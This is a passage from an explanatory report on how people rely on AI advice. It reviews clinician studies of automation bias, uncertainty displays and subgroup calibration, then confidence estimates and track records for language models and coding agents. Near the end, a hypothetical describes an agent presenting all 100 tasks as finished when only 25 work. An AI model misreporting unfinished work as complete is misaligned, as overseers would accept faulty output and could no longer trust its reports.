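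Accuracy rose by about one point, from 63% to 65% after rounding. It rose 3 points on images where the AI was right and fell 7 points on images where the AI was wrong. The AI was right on 19 of the 24 images, so the gains slightly outweighed the losses. Accepting its advice every time would have produced 79% accuracy.

*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025) found a much stronger response to AI advice. In Sweden, 181 primary care doctors and 78 medical students diagnosed 21 photographs of eardrums, then saw the same photographs again with probabilities for three possible diagnoses. One of the researchers had invented the probabilities, which pointed to the right diagnosis for 18 of the 21. Accuracy rose from 64% to 75% overall and from 67% to 83% where the "AI" was right, but fell from 41% to 25% where it was wrong.

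The published counts make it possible to compare how often each group changed its mind for the better and for the worse.

| | Started wrong, AI right: ended up right | Started right, AI wrong: ended up wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists | 139 of 1,384 (10%) | 82 of 569 (14%) |
| Primary care doctors and students | 784 of 1,530 (51%) | 174 of 322 (54%) |

The dermatologists followed the AI far less often, but neither group accepted good advice more often than bad. The lay people who judged skin images in Cao and colleagues' experiment showed the same pattern.

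Both rows have limitations. Küper and colleagues counted any mark near the middle of the scale as wrong, so a dermatologist who moved most of the way towards the right answer could count as not having changed. In 284 of 3,132 cases, participants in the eardrum study also abandoned a right answer that the AI agreed with, so some changes were just second thoughts.

Neither study gave clinicians a useful signal of when to doubt the AI. Küper and colleagues placed the AI's mark at a random distance from the end of the scale, so its apparent confidence didn't indicate how likely it was to be right. The experiments therefore show how well clinicians can detect errors using only their own knowledge, but not whether a calibrated confidence number would have helped.

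Experience gave limited protection against the AI's errors. On the three photographs where the AI was wrong, accuracy fell from 56% to 36% among doctors with at least 11 years of experience and from 35% to 17% among students. The experienced doctors were still right more often, but mainly because they had started from a higher level. Their average confidence on these photographs hardly changed, which suggests they didn't notice that their answers had got worse. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reports a similar mismatch. Clinicians were right in 62.5% of cases when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it didn't, and their confidence did not follow the AI's accuracy.

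### What if the AI stays silent when it is unsure?

A designer could hide uncertain predictions instead of showing them with a low confidence score. Clinicians should then perform as they would have without an AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested that assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) with 259 clinicians from nine American states, most of whom worked in hospital medicine.

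Each clinician read nine cases of patients who were struggling to breathe. The cause could be pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of them, and each is treated differently. The clinicians handled the first three cases without the AI. For the other six, one group saw the AI's score for every condition. For the second group, the researchers replaced some scores with the message "the model defers to you". They hid the scores for every wrong prediction, plus a few right ones to imitate an imperfect system. The results below cover only the predictions hidden from the second group.

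| | Right treatment decisions | Treated without needing it | Needed treatment but missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| AI's prediction shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| AI defers | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions removed the increase in unnecessary treatment but not the increase in missed treatment. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the lack of a pneumonia prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have it, or that the conditions with a visible score came to mind more easily. The increase in missed treatment remained even though every clinician in that group had ticked a box confirming that the AI might still have predicted the condition.

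Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used decision-support software and by only 2 points among those who had. This difference suggests that familiarity or training might help, but the researchers did not test it statistically, and the two groups also differed in age, sex and profession.

Designers need to consider that clinicians also draw conclusions from a missing number. Showing "right in 120 of 200 similar cases" would at least keep clinicians aware of the condition, although the experiment didn't compare showing a low number with showing none. A real system would also be worse at choosing what to hide, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to find the AI's errors.

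### Do uncertainty displays improve clinical decisions?

In *Uncertainty-Awareness in AI-Augmented Decision-Making*, Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian (2025) gave 101 health professionals and advanced medical students diagnostic recommendations from an AI, with no, moderate or high levels of information about its uncertainty. Both the moderate and high levels gave participants a more accurate picture of the AI and improved the measure of mental effort. The high level did not make the AI seem more transparent.

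Jaki and colleagues conclude that a moderate amount of information best supports appropriate reliance. They base this partly on a mediation analysis, a statistical method for tracing an effect through intermediate steps, which linked appropriate reliance to a better understanding of the AI and to mental effort, but not to how transparent the AI seemed. Such an analysis can't prove that one step caused the next, since people who understand an AI well may also be better at diagnosis. Their conclusion fits the case for a short display, with details available for those who want them.

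Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, tested a coloured map that shows where an AI is unsure of the outline it has drawn around infected tissue on a scan of the spine. Surgeons can use the outline to plan an operation. Nine physicians each reviewed 30 scans, half with the map and half without.

| Average per review | Outline only | Outline and uncertainty map |
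|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Rated quality of the outline (1 to 5) | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Review time | 45 seconds | 39 seconds |

The study doesn't show that the map led to better decisions. The physicians rated the outlines but did not correct them or plan treatment, so the study didn't measure whether they caught more mistakes. Higher average trust isn't necessarily a benefit, because the researchers deliberately drew a third of the scans from those with the poorest outlines, and a useful map should have lowered trust in these. The published averages don't separate good outlines from bad ones, so they don't show whether it did. Physicians may have saved time because they went straight to the doubtful areas, or because a reassuring map made them less thorough.

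The map did contain useful information. The AI misclassified 2% of the image in the third of scans where it was most certain, and 18% in the third where it was least certain. The map also highlighted the faulty area in four of five scans where the AI had clearly failed. That result measures how well the map located errors, not how well the physicians did, and five scans are too few to estimate the map's reliability.

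Other research has the same gap. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies published between 2015 and October 2025. Only 57 measured trust, most of them through questionnaires, and only 6 checked whether trust matched the AI's accuracy. Among 53 studies of explanations or uncertainty displays, 38 reported benefits such as better accuracy or easier interpretation, while 22 found that some formats added mental effort or led to overreliance. (Some studies found both.)

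Even studies that record decisions can be hard to interpret. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) had 10 trainee radiologists read mammograms, then read them again four weeks later with an AI's suspicion level (none, low, medium or high). The trainees changed their classification in 9.7% of readings. Of the breasts that experts considered suspicious, they flagged 72% without the AI and 82% with it. But no group read the images twice without the AI, so seeing the images a second time may explain part of the improvement.

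Hospitals can't easily tell from daily use whether clinicians are relying on an AI appropriately. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed radiologists who used an AI to detect blood clots in the lungs of real patients. Soon after the AI arrived, they began disagreeing with it much less often, which could mean that they had learned when it was right or that they had stopped questioning it. Hospitals also can't assume that experience will correct inappropriate reliance, since *Doctors vs. Algorithms* found that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

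### Accuracy that varies between patients

Medical AI systems often perform differently from one hospital or group of patients to another. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) evaluated a commercial warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The developer had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but at the University of Michigan's hospital it was 0.63. The system raised alerts in 6,971 of 38,455 hospital stays and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis. Doctors at that hospital needed to know that an alert was right in 843 of 6,971 cases, or 12%.

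Skin tone can affect an AI system's performance as much as location can. *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (Daneshjou et al., 2022) tested three AI systems for skin disease. An AUC of 0.50 is no better than guessing, and the systems' AUCs were between 0.61 and 0.72 on the lightest skin and between 0.50 and 0.57 on the darkest. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues (2021) found that AI systems for reading chest X-rays were more likely to miss disease in women, in patients under 20 and in Black patients.

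A clinician who sees only an overall figure for an AI's reliability can't know which patients call for more caution about its advice. They may instead decide how much to trust it by how serious the case is. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* surveyed 57 acute care clinicians, and 75% said they would trust an AI's advice about stable patients, compared with 44% for critically ill ones. More caution is reasonable when a mistake could be fatal, but the severity of an illness doesn't show how often the AI is right about it.

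Barda and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Bias in Prediction Models by Improving Subpopulation Calibration*, used a multicalibration algorithm to correct two widely used medical risk calculators, one for heart disease and stroke and one for broken bones, with records of more than a million patients in Israel for each. Before the correction, both calculators were well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated in many groups defined by combinations of age, sex, ethnicity, income and immigration history.

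For each group, the researchers compared the average predicted risk with how often the event occurred. After the correction, the variance of this measure across groups was 98.8% lower for the heart calculator and 94.3% lower for the fracture calculator. Variance uses squared differences, so the typical spread fell by less, about 89% and 76%.

The method can also help when a disease is new. In early 2020, before detailed records of COVID-19 patients were available, Barda and another team took a model that predicted severe respiratory infections and adjusted it to match published COVID-19 death rates. When they later tested it on patients, it classed 15% of them as high-risk, and that group included 88% of those who died.

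These results are stronger than those described earlier on general datasets, probably because the calculators came from other countries and needed a lot of correction. A hospital with a model trained on its own patients should expect a smaller improvement. Barda and colleagues also studied only the predictions, not whether doctors would treat patients better with the corrected figures.

### What clinicians are told in practice

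Sendak and colleagues (2020) proposed a "model facts" label, a one-page summary similar to the label on a medicine. Their example, for a sepsis model at Duke University's hospital, covers what the model predicts, which patients it is for, how accurate it was in tests and when not to use it. A label like this could list accuracy by age, sex or hospital. The doctor would still have to remember the right figure when a patient arrives, and decide which one applies if the patient belongs to several groups.

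American rules require something similar for AI in certified health-record software. Since 1 January 2025, developers who supply predictive tools as part of that software have had to give users access to a list of facts about each tool, including how they tested its validity and fairness. The rules don't set a standard list of patient groups or require a figure next to each prediction. In December 2025, the government's health technology office proposed abolishing these "model card" requirements as part of wider deregulation.

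The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring the instructions for a high-risk system to state, where appropriate, how well it performs for the specific groups of people it is meant for. Many medical devices that contain AI count as high-risk. This duty was originally due to apply to them from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year. As Strong and colleagues note, the Act also requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Still, a hospital could receive subgroup figures in a manual and never show them to the doctor who uses the system.

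No published experiment appears to have tested whether model facts labels or subgroup disclosures change clinicians' decisions. Interviews suggest that doctors want the information. In *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences*, a study of an AI that sorts chest X-rays, one doctor asked for the AI's sensitivity and specificity before trusting it. Another had heard in a briefing that its sensitivity was high and felt reassured that an X-ray the AI labelled normal probably was normal.

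That inference is reasonable if disease is rare among the patients, but sensitivity alone doesn't justify it, because how often a result is right also depends on the base rate, as with the fraud alarms. A label that reported how often "normal" results were right in each type of clinic would spare doctors from having to work this out.

### Time, alarms, liability and the wish for a firm answer

Busy clinicians may not have time to read an AI's probabilities and make the checks they prompt. In the radiology experiment, clinicians spent an average of 2.8 minutes on each patient, and showing the AI's probabilities added about 4%, or about 11 minutes over 100 patients. The checks could take much longer. If one in ten of those patients needed a five-minute conversation with a colleague, that would add 50 minutes. A hospital that wants doctors to act on an AI's low confidence has to allow time for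 these checks, or doctors will learn to ignore it.

Alert fatigue, the habit of dismissing warnings after too many false ones, is a stronger objection to pop-up messages than to a number beside the AI's answer. The sepsis system in Michigan raised alerts in 18% of hospital stays, and about seven in eight were false. Strong and colleagues report that frequent false alarms add to clinicians' work and disrupt it. A message such as "right in 12 of 100 similar alerts" would be accurate but would give doctors a good reason to stop reading the alerts. When so many alerts are false, the developer should improve the model or send fewer of them.

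Doctors may also worry about how a displayed figure would look in court. Thirteen papers in Strong and colleagues' review hold that the clinician remains responsible for the decision. A doctor who overrides an answer marked "right in 180 of 200 similar cases" and turns out to be wrong could have trouble defending the choice, even if the patient was clearly unusual. A doctor who accepts an answer marked "right in 120 of 200" without checking it could have trouble too. Either fear could change how doctors respond to the figure, but they face no legal risk in experiments with old X-rays.

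Agarwal and colleagues considered whether fear of liability could explain their results, but the data don't fit that explanation. A radiologist who feared liability might raise an estimate when the AI's was higher but refuse to lower it when the AI's was lower. The radiologists in the study did lower their estimates when the AI gave a condition a very low probability. Doctors treating real patients might be less willing to do so.

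Clinicians may also simply want to know what to do, since they have to treat or not treat and a probability leaves that decision to them. But some complain that AI systems are too definite. A radiologist interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* said, "The software will never say that it doesn't know." A display can address both concerns by giving a firm answer with its track record, for example "Pneumonia likely. Answers like this were right for 36 of 40 patients." The hospital still has to specify how likely a disease must be to justify each treatment, since a doctor might reasonably give antibiotics at 40% but would want to be much surer before operating.

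## Does the same approach work for language models and AI agents?

The same approach works only partly for language models and AI agents. A developer can count how often a language model answers a certain kind of question correctly, or how often an agent, a system that works through a task in many steps, finishes a certain kind of job. But scoring this work is harder than checking a diagnosis, and developers replace their models every few months. In experiments, warnings and confidence displays have often changed how many of a language model's answers people accept, but have seldom helped them tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

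### What counts as a right answer

An AI that reads X-rays for pneumonia answers yes or no, and that answer is right or wrong. A language model's answer may contain ten separate claims. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are unrelated, all ten will be right only 60% of the time. If the errors always occur together, all ten will be right 95% of the time, and if no answer contains more than one error, 50% of the time. An overseer who plans to paste the whole answer into a report needs to know how often whole answers are right, while someone who wants a single date from it needs to know how often dates are right.

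Long tasks have a similar problem. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never repairs a mistake will complete a 100-step task without error about 37% of the time. Real agents fix some of their mistakes, so a developer can't calculate the success rate from per-step accuracy and has to score finished tasks.

That takes skilled people, and the result depends on what they look for. In its *Research Update* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined code written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model at the time. The model's success rate on automatic tests was 38%, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR also assessed whether a software project could adopt the code as it stood, which requires adequate tests and documentation as well as working code. It concluded that automatic scoring overestimates what agents can do.

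Errors can also be discovered late. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a set of mathematical results that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. The next day, the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, and more fixes followed that month. Anyone who compiled a track record on the day of release could have counted the three withdrawn manuscripts as successes.

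Because expert time is expensive, developers often use another AI to score the work, but the AI grader also makes mistakes. Suppose it passes 90% of good answers and rejects 90% of bad ones. If a model is right on 95% of one set of questions, the grader will pass 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10, or 86%, of its answers. If the model is right on only 25% of another set, the grader will pass 30%. The real difference of 70 points shrinks to 56, and the model looks more accurate on the second set than it is. Experts can correct for this if they score a random sample themselves and measure how often the grader is wrong.

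### Where the confidence comes from

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) lists three ways to estimate a language model's confidence. A developer can use the probability the model gave each word it wrote, ask the model to state its confidence as a number, or ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Each method has a weakness. A model may split its probability between "doctor" and "physician" even when the fact itself isn't uncertain. The numbers that models state are often too high. Repeating the question won't expose an error the model makes every time.

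Developers can correct these numbers with scored past answers, as they can for an X-ray AI, but again one correction may not suit every group. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) found that models trained mainly on English, such as LLaMA 3, were well calibrated only in English. Aya, a model built for many languages, was overconfident in all of them. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and developers usually read its confidence from the last one. Some earlier layers gave better-calibrated confidence across languages, and the paper proposes choosing the layers separately for each language.

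Software can easily detect a prompt's language, but most useful groups are harder to define because a prompt is just text, without the columns for age and sex that a hospital's records have. Detommaso and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, create groups in two ways. One is to convert prompts into points in a mathematical space where similar texts lie close together, and treat each cluster as a group. The other is to have the language model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt, and group together the prompts that get a "yes" to the same question. They report better calibration and accuracy than existing methods on several question-answering datasets.

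Groups based on yes-or-no questions have an advantage in a display because they come with names. An overseer can understand "right in 132 of 200 answers to questions that ask for a date", but "right in 132 of 200 answers in cluster 14" is no more informative than "similar cases". The model will sometimes mislabel a prompt. The count is still valid if the same model labels both the old prompts and the new one, but it then describes prompts that the model labels as asking for a date.

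### Doubt expressed in words

Language models can also express doubt in a sentence. In an early test of this, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024, *I'm Not Sure, But…*) asked 404 people difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. For some, the answers could express doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…"), and for others, in general terms ("It's not clear, but…").

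People who saw the AI express doubt in the first person agreed with it less often and got more questions right than people who saw no doubt. A follow-up analysis suggests that these people accepted fewer wrong answers. The general phrasing had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

Kim and colleagues chose at random which answers would include a phrase expressing doubt, so participants couldn't use these phrases to judge whether an answer was wrong. The phrases may have reminded participants to check answers, for instance by following the links in them. Such reminders are useful, but they don't help an overseer decide which answers to check first, and people might stop noticing reminders they see every day.

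To separate a general drop in acceptance from better judgement, suppose the AI answers yes-or-no questions and is right a share *r* of the time. People accept a share *a* of its right answers and a share *b* of its wrong ones, and give the opposite answer when they reject one. Then

accuracy = *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × (1 − *b*).

If the AI is right half the time, this simplifies to ½ + (*a* − *b*)/2, so accuracy stays the same when people accept fewer right and wrong answers and both rates fall by the same amount. If the AI is right 90% of the time, lowering both rates by ten percentage points lowers accuracy by eight points. The same warning can therefore look harmless in an experiment with many wrong answers but reduce accuracy in an office where the AI is usually right.

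Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured both kinds of error with 400 participants. Each person answered two law-school admission questions and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers mixed good and bad advice at random. One group saw the advice unchanged. The others saw it with a warning to verify it, with the model's uncertain words highlighted, or rewritten to guide them towards the answer without stating it.

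The changes reduced overreliance, but mostly because people took less advice of any kind, including good advice. Only the warning improved appropriate reliance, and only on the admission questions. There were just two of these, so the result may depend on which ones were used. Highlighting had the least effect on reliance and made people think less of the advice. With the indirect advice, people were better at sticking with their own right answers but took significantly longer. In some situations, participants became more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the advice than after deciding well.

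UC Irvine (2025) reported a more hopeful result. It found that people misjudge how reliable language tools are, but that adding phrases of uncertainty can help them gauge accuracy. The phrases need to appear where the model is likely to be wrong. In the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues, expressions of doubt helped only when they marked real errors.

A developer can check phrases like "I'm fairly sure" the same way as percentages. If a model begins 160 answers with that phrase and 104 of them are right, the phrase corresponds to 65% accuracy for that model on those questions. Showing the count next to the phrase would also spare readers from guessing what it means, since people interpret "fairly sure" very differently.

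### Scores, labels and highlighted words

Some interfaces show how uncertain a model is about each part of an answer. Villavicencio and colleagues tested this with 192 people and eight yes-or-no medical questions, of which a language model had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no uncertainty display, one saw a bar for the whole answer, one saw a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, and one saw uncertain words shaded in red.

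| Uncertainty shown for | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| Whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Each step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Each word | 89% | 57% | 65% |

None of the displays improved accuracy. Shading the uncertain words made people accept about six percentage points more of both right and wrong answers, so it didn't help them tell the two apart. The whole-answer bar appears to have narrowed the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, but that could be chance.

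Such a result is easy to misread. By the formula above, if the AI had been right 90% of the time and people had accepted its answers at the same rates, accuracy would have risen from 79% with no display to 84% with the shaded words. The shading would have looked like a success, even though it helped no one spot an error and a person who accepted every answer would have scored 90%.

Detail also affected how much people checked. Participants who saw scores for each step clicked on a link for 32% of questions, compared with 56% for those shown no uncertainty, and searched the web less often. The researchers suggest that the diagram may have let people assess the answer without outside help. But the scores came from the same model that wrote the answer, so these participants were replacing an independent check with the model's scores for its own answer.

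The researchers deliberately kept the models' usual overconfidence, so the study didn't test well-calibrated confidence. Besides their level of detail, the displays also differed in appearance and in how uncertainty was calculated.

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, with 5,151 American adults. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some screenshots expressed high or low confidence in the answer, as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a phrase. Each confidence level appeared with both right and wrong answers.

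On a five-point scale of perceived accuracy, high-confidence answers averaged 3.77 and low-confidence answers 3.62. Even the low-confidence answers averaged above the middle of the scale, although someone who took "30%" literally would have thought the answer was probably wrong. Ratings of right and wrong answers also differed by only about 0.15, so people could hardly tell them apart. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of display no longer affected their trust. The study measured opinions about a single answer, so people who see many answers and have to act on them might pay more attention to the numbers.

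Confusion about the word "confidence" may be part of the problem. Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight chatbot users. Some thought the percentage was the chance that the answer was right, and others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or matched its source. One took high confidence to mean the AI had already double-checked its answer, which would give a user less reason to check it. Several switched between meanings during the interview. A count such as "right in 170 of 200 questions about drug doses" would rule out most of these readings, but this experiment did not test one.

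### Learning an agent's record by watching it

People can use an AI's track record well when they see it build up. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) organised quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI agents over 24 games. The agents were between 30% and 80% accurate, but players knew them only by nicknames, so they had to judge them by their performance.

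In one part of the game, an agent could answer for the whole team, and a wrong answer lost points. Teams could mute an agent for the rest of the game, and the agent's recent accuracy best predicted whether they did. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their agents on, and together the teams gained 79% of the points that muting with perfect foresight would have added. But 73% of the mutings came too late, after some agents had already lost points.

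In the other part, the human players agreed on an answer, saw two agents' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The players' accuracy rose from 43% to 82%. Choosing an agent at random would have given 59%, and always choosing the better of the two agents' answers would have given 78%. This is clear complementarity, which is rare in such research, though the question writers had looked for questions where people and AI have different strengths.

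The agents' confidence scores contributed little to this result. When teams relied on those scores, they were right only 52% of the time. Different people had built the agents, so "90%" from one did not mean the same as "90%" from another. Experience was more useful. When the two agents disagreed, teams chose the right one 27% of the time early on and 75% by the end.

The players found out quickly which agents were right, but many overseers never do. Some of the improvement may also have come from getting used to the game. A table of each agent's past accuracy by subject might have let teams mute a weak agent before it lost them points, but they weren't given one. Gor and colleagues recommend showing users where an AI has succeeded and failed in each subject as they work with it.

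### OpenAI's figures for different kinds of task

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) measures how the company's researchers use coding agents. The table shows OpenAI's estimates of how often agents completed tasks without human help, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Type of task | Period in 2026 | Completed without help |
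|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | March | 23% |
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | October | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | March | 13% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | October | 35% |
| Watching training runs for problems | 1 August to 18 October | 79% |
| Writing code that runs models for users | 1 August to 18 October | 25% |

These figures could help a researcher plan how closely to supervise each task. Someone who knows only the 46% might supervise every task equally. With the last two rows, they can leave an agent to watch a training run and set aside time to help with code that runs models. The figures also come from real work, so they avoid a weakness of test records, which mislead if the system behaves differently in use.

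But they don't show how likely finished work is to be right. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks that require writing code to run models and succeeds in 25. If it gives up or asks for help in 60 of the 75 failures, the researcher receives 40 finished programs, of which 25 work, or 63%. If it presents all 100 as finished, only 25% work. An overseer deciding whether to accept a program needs to know what share of the finished programs work, and can't calculate that from the success rate alone. For training runs, as for fraud alarms, the overseer would also want separate figures for false alarms and missed problems.

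The table also has no figures that combine task type and length. The 79% and 25% aren't a breakdown of the 46%, because they cover a different period and tasks of unspecified length. An overseer who gives an agent a three-hour job watching a training run can't tell whether to expect 79%, 46% or something else. The table doesn't give the number of tasks behind each percentage either, so the overseer can't judge how precise it is.

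The success rate also depends on which tasks researchers give to agents, and OpenAI cautions that those choices may have changed between March and October. Suppose an agent completes 80% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If the share of easy tasks rises from 20% to 50%, its success rate will rise from 24% to 45%, almost the same increase as in the table, although the agent is no better than before. A researcher who starts delegating tasks that colleagues do themselves should expect a lower success rate than theirs.

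How the company treats unclear results also matters. The Rundown AI notes that the success charts in an earlier OpenAI report, from September, left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, the success rate without the unclear ones is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

Overseers can also step in during long tasks. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, on the September report, says that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Many tasks that agents can't complete alone are therefore still worth giving them if someone is watching. Knowing the stage at which such tasks usually go wrong would help that person more than knowing how often they fail overall.

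All of these records are hard to keep current. If a team gives an agent ten tasks of one type each week and experts score them all, collecting 200 results takes 20 weeks, and a new model may have replaced the agent by then. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI needs for research are also getting harder to measure.

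A partial solution is to pool the new model's early results with the old model's record, just as a small group's results can be pooled with the wider average. If the old model completed 25% of tasks and the new one has completed 12 of its first 20, weighting the old rate as 20 cases gives an estimate of (12 + 5) / 40, or about 43%. If the new model really is much better, overseers who follow this estimate will do work they could have left to the agent.
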